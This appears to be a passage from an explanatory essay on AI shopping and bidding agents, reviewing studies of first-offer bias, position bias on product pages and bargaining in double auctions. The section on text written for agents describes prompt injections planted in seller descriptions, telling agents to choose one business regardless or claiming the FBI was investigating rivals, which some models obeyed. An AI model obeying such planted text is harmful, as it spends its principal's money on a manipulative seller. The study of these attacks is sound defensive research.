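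A short description can be enough to calculate all of the bids. Suppose five of the ten routes are in the north of a city and five are in the south. Each route would earn a company $30,000 a year, and the company would need a $50,000 depot on each side it serves. One northern route alone would then lose $20,000, two would earn $10,000, and all ten would earn $200,000. A language-model agent could work out the value of every combination from this description in ordinary words. In a single Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction without false names, the company would have no reason to lie to its agent, because the agent would only pass on what the company told it.

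Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The principal may not be able to say everything that matters, as when the manager forgets to mention a shortage of drivers. Or the agent may misunderstand what the principal says. If the agent took the $50,000 to be the cost of each route rather than each depot, it would conclude that every combination loses money and place no bids. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to delegate more readily when their preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mainly has to weigh price against speed, while a buyer also cares about schools, commuting time, the layout and much else, and small errors about each can together lead the agent to choose the wrong house.

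The manager can't check 1,023 bids, but could check three or four. Shahidi and colleagues argue that an agent must learn when to act alone and when to go back to its principal. Before the auction, the bus company's agent could report that it was about to bid nothing for all ten routes and ask whether that was right. The agents in Project Deal couldn't ask such questions, though the snowboard's owner could have answered one about it in a few seconds.

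## Errors that agents bring to open marketplaces

Project Deal's agents traded among colleagues who had little reason to cheat one another. On an open marketplace, an agent may have to choose from hundreds of unfamiliar sellers, some of them dishonest. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make such markets more efficient by making it easier to search and communicate, since a program can read every listing and question every seller without getting tired. In simulated markets, however, agents have skipped most of the listings, taken the first offer they received and lost good trades by asking for too much.

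### The first adequate offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft built to study agents on both sides of a sale. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searched a catalogue and messaged restaurants, whose agents replied with offers. It then paid for one. In a second market, the agents hired contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

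A purchase had value only if it met the whole request, and the researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, the right meal was worth $40, and a customer who paid $18 for it gained $22. A customer who had asked for outdoor seating and paid $18 for the same meal at a restaurant without it lost the $18.

When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries and page through the results.

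The agents also favored the first offer too heavily. Every model chose it between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was sometimes smaller. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

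People also settle for the first adequate offer, often sensibly, because looking further takes time. But a program loses almost nothing by waiting, and this market's scoring didn't penalize delay. If three offers are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $15 and $25, the first costs $20 on average and the cheapest $17.50, so an agent that takes the first wastes an average of $2.50 of its principal's money.

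The effect on sellers could be worse. A restaurant that cuts its prices but replies second wins hardly any customers, so it would do better to spend the money on replying faster. Budish and colleagues described the same race for speed on stock exchanges, and their remedy might work here too. A platform could hold all offers for a minute and then deliver them together. Deferred acceptance also removes the advantage of speed, because no seat becomes final until every application has been considered.

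Newer models in the study still had the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most recent, was among the quickest to accept.

### Longer lists and worse choices

The agents did worse when they had more options. When Bansal and colleagues lengthened the search results from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gain in the larger restaurant market fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that chose perfectly would have lost nothing, because it could have ignored the extra businesses. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at a higher reasoning setting.

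Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't make better purchases. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list fills the agent's context window with conversations about unsuitable restaurants and makes an early offer more likely to come from one of them. An agent that tends to accept early offers would then be more likely to buy the wrong meal.

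An agent that chooses badly from 100 restaurants may also rank 1,000 flats badly. This weakens the case that agents could make deferred acceptance practical in large markets by ranking thousands of jobs or flats for their principals.

### Position, price and labels

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, left out the search and studied only the final choice. They showed agents a mock shopping page with eight real products, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent had to buy one for "a typical person". They made 500 versions of each page, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each.

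They summarised the choices with a standard model of consumer demand, in which the probability of choosing product j is

e^(Uⱼ) ÷ Σ e^(Uₖ)

Here Uⱼ is a score that adds up the effects of the product's row, column, labels, price, rating and reviews, and the sum covers all eight products. The first two rows of the table use the published estimates to show how often an agent would choose a product in the best and worst places on the page if all eight products were otherwise identical. Without any position effect, each of these figures would be 12.5 percent. The other rows start with a product that the agent would choose 10 percent of the time and show how one change affects that figure.

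| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best place | 27% (top row, second column) | 37% (top row, first column) | 20% (top row, third column) |
| Worst place | 3% (bottom row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
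| Price 10 percent lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise it by only about 17 percent.

People also favour products near the top of a page and products that the platform recommends. The models' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to earlier estimates for human shoppers. Allouah and colleagues didn't test people on the same pages, so there is no human figure to compare with the 27 or 37 percent. But the three models differ so much from each other that at least some of them must differ from people in the size of these effects.

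The position effects also seem to conflict with a result from the Microsoft market, where GPT-4.1 chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of their order in the search results. In that market, the agent used the list only to decide which businesses to contact, whereas on the shopping page the agent had to choose a product immediately and from more options.

Some of the agents' choices were mistakes regardless of their principals' tastes. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheapest listing more than 63 percent of the time and GPT-4o more than 25 percent. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper listing about 9 percent of the time. All of them did better when the price difference was larger. In a similar test where one product was rated 0.1 points higher,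 GPT-4o failed to choose it in 72 percent of trials, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it.

Newer models make fewer of these obvious mistakes, but the effect of a product's position on the page has been harder to remove. Telling agents to ignore position hardly helped, and the effect remained when they read a plain text list instead of a picture of the page. But *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning effort. A principal who picks a low-effort setting to save money may therefore get worse purchases.

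A new model can also shift the bias instead of reducing it. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release favoured the top one. A shop that had paid for a good position could lose its advantage when the model changes.

Platforms can protect sellers by showing each agent the products in a different random order, which gives every seller the same average position. The shuffling doesn't help a buyer whose agent picks a worse product because of its position. Similarly, a strategy-proof rule doesn't help a family whose agent ranks schools too high because they come early in the city's alphabetical list.

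### Text written for agents to read

A dishonest seller can try to influence an agent through a product description. Bansal and colleagues had restaurants and contractors add five kinds of manipulative text to their descriptions. False awards, invented customer reviews and warnings that competitors might give you food poisoning would be familiar to human shoppers. The other two kinds were prompt injections, passages disguised as instructions from whoever runs the agent. The milder injection was an instruction to choose this business regardless of anything else the agent read, and the stronger one included a claim that the FBI was investigating the others.

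A person who found such an instruction on a menu would probably dismiss it. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often followed it and sent all their payments to the manipulative business. The two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were also misled by false awards and invented reviews. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulation, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. Newer and larger models did clearly better, but the texts were fixed in advance, whereas a real seller could keep rewriting a description until one version worked.

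Sellers may not need to lie to influence shopping agents. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by almost 24 points.

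In a sealed-bid auction, the same attack would target the agent's estimate of the item's value. Suppose a hidden instruction in the catalogue leads an agent to value a $10 painting at $30. In a second-price auction, a bidder's best strategy is to bid what it thinks the item is worth, so the agent will bid $30. If the seller has also placed a false bid of $29, the principal pays $29.

### Bargaining over a known surplus

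Sellers and buyers can also lose by knowing too much about each other. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in double auctions, where buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. Most of the models were much newer than those in the shopping experiments. In each auction, copies of one model ran three buyers and three sellers, and each trader could buy or sell one unit.

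1. Every agent submits one price without seeing the others. Buyers can't bid above their value, and sellers can't ask for less than their cost.
2. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on.
3. A pair trades halfway between its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The auction stops at the first pair that fails this test.

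In one condition, the agents knew the order of the buyers' values and the order of the sellers' costs, but no exact amounts except their own. In another, they knew every value and cost. The table shows what share of the possible gains from trade the agents achieved.

| Model | Rankings known | Exact values and costs known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
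| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with the exact figures. The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but trades failed because the buyers bid less than the sellers asked. Completing every profitable trade between these pairs would have produced over 99 percent of the possible gains.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $30. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for $40 and the buyer might bid $65, and they trade at the midpoint, $52.50. If both know that there is $50 to share, the seller might ask for $65, which still leaves the buyer $15, and the buyer might bid $45, which leaves the seller $15. Either price would benefit both sides, but if neither gives way, they don't trade and they lose the $50.

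Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily solve this, because any price between $30 and $80 can be an equilibrium and the two sides can't work out from theory which one to expect. If the seller asks for $65, the buyer's best reply is to bid $65, and if the buyer bids $45, the seller's best reply is to ask for $45. The losses were largest where even the least valuable profitable trade had a large margin. Where that margin was small, the exact figures helped several models, perhaps because they showed there was no room to ask for more.

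Claude Opus 5.5's 64 percent doesn't show that it trades worse than people or random programs, because it had only one attempt and they could try repeatedly. In a 1993 experiment, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let programs trade by naming random prices. As long as the programs couldn't trade at a loss, they captured nearly all the possible gains, but they could keep naming new prices until they found a match. If the $80 buyer bids at random between $0 and $80, and the $30 seller asks at random between $30 and $100, a single attempt succeeds only about 22 percent of the time, while the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 99 percent. In Vernon Smith's experiments with people, published in 1962, prices moved towards the competitive level, but the traders could also revise their offers and trade over several periods.

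Bargaining experiments in the same study suggest that more attempts would help. A buyer and a seller who both knew the exact figures took turns making offers. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreed price p as 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², where v is the buyer's value and c is the seller's cost. An equal split scores 1, and a price that gives one side everything scores 0. With only two messages, an offer and an answer, Claude Opus 5.5's agreements averaged 0.24. With six, they averaged 0.92. But Grok 4.7's agreements remained one-sided, and its sellers took almost 99 percent of the gains when they made the first offer.

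With only two messages, the models were closer to textbook theory than people are. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the single offer got 97 percent of the gains on average, and the buyers accepted because a small gain was better than none. In comparable experiments, people often reject such a small share out of anger, so proposers usually offer more.

A double auction that trades at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price isn't strategy-proof, since a buyer who bids $10 less and still trades pays $5 less. Preston McAfee designed a strategy-proof version in 1992. It sometimes cancels the least valuable trade and uses that trade's bid and asking price to set the prices for the others. If three trades were worth $60, $40 and $10, cancelling the last would lose about 9 percent of the gains. But even an agent that knew everyone's figures would have no reason to bid anything but its own value.

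Hiding the exact figures is simpler, but it can keep agents from finding better exchanges when they trade several goods. With ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models achieved more when they knew each other's exact values. With two kinds, Erdogan and colleagues also gave all the figures to a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed a trade for both sides to accept or reject. All four models tested this way came close to the maximum. But the experimenters supplied the figures, so this doesn't show whether agents would report them honestly.

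Some of the failures were slips rather than hard bargaining. A Claude Sonnet 5 buyer that valued an item at $41.40 accepted a price of $55, although it had just concluded in its private reasoning that it should refuse. A safeguard blocked the deal. The model attempted 13 such losing trades in 180 negotiations where it didn't know the other side's exact figure, and none in 90 where it did. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so a higher setting might prevent these slips. Until it does, even a strategy-proof auction needs a check that the submitted bid matches the agent's conclusion.

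### Contributions to a common pool

Some behaviour that worries designers isn't a mistake from the principal's point of view. The usual public goods game is the common pool that Balaguer and colleagues studied, with the pool divided equally among the players. Keeping one's money is a dominant strategy in that game, although the group gains from every contribution.

In public goods games, people contribute even though the textbook prediction is that they won't. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of laboratory experiments found that they typically start by contributing about half of what they could, and contribute less as the game goes on. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models free-ride in these games, contributing less than other language models. So in this case, better reasoning moves agents towards the textbook prediction and away from what people do at the start.

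The trading experiments offer mixed support. When two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, knowing the exact values lowered the total gains for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. These models made more counteroffers that helped themselves but reduced the total. Knowing the values raised the total for GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, but two of those three had more room to improve because they had achieved only about 70 percent of the possible gains without the exact values. The six-message bargaining results also show that strong models can settle on a fairly equal split. The instructions also matter, because Erdogan and colleagues told their agents to care only about their own gains.

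Marketplaces depend on voluntary contributions such as honest reviews, which take customers time to write and benefit other customers. An agent whose only goal is to make good purchases for its principal has no reason to write one, even though the shopping agents relied heavily on ratings when they chose what to buy. A platform could offer a small discount for each review, but that would give agents a reason to write reviews even when they had nothing useful to report.

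The pool game is easier to fix. If the organiser divides the pool in proportion to contributions, a model that free-rides because it has correctly calculated that it gains more that way should contribute in full.
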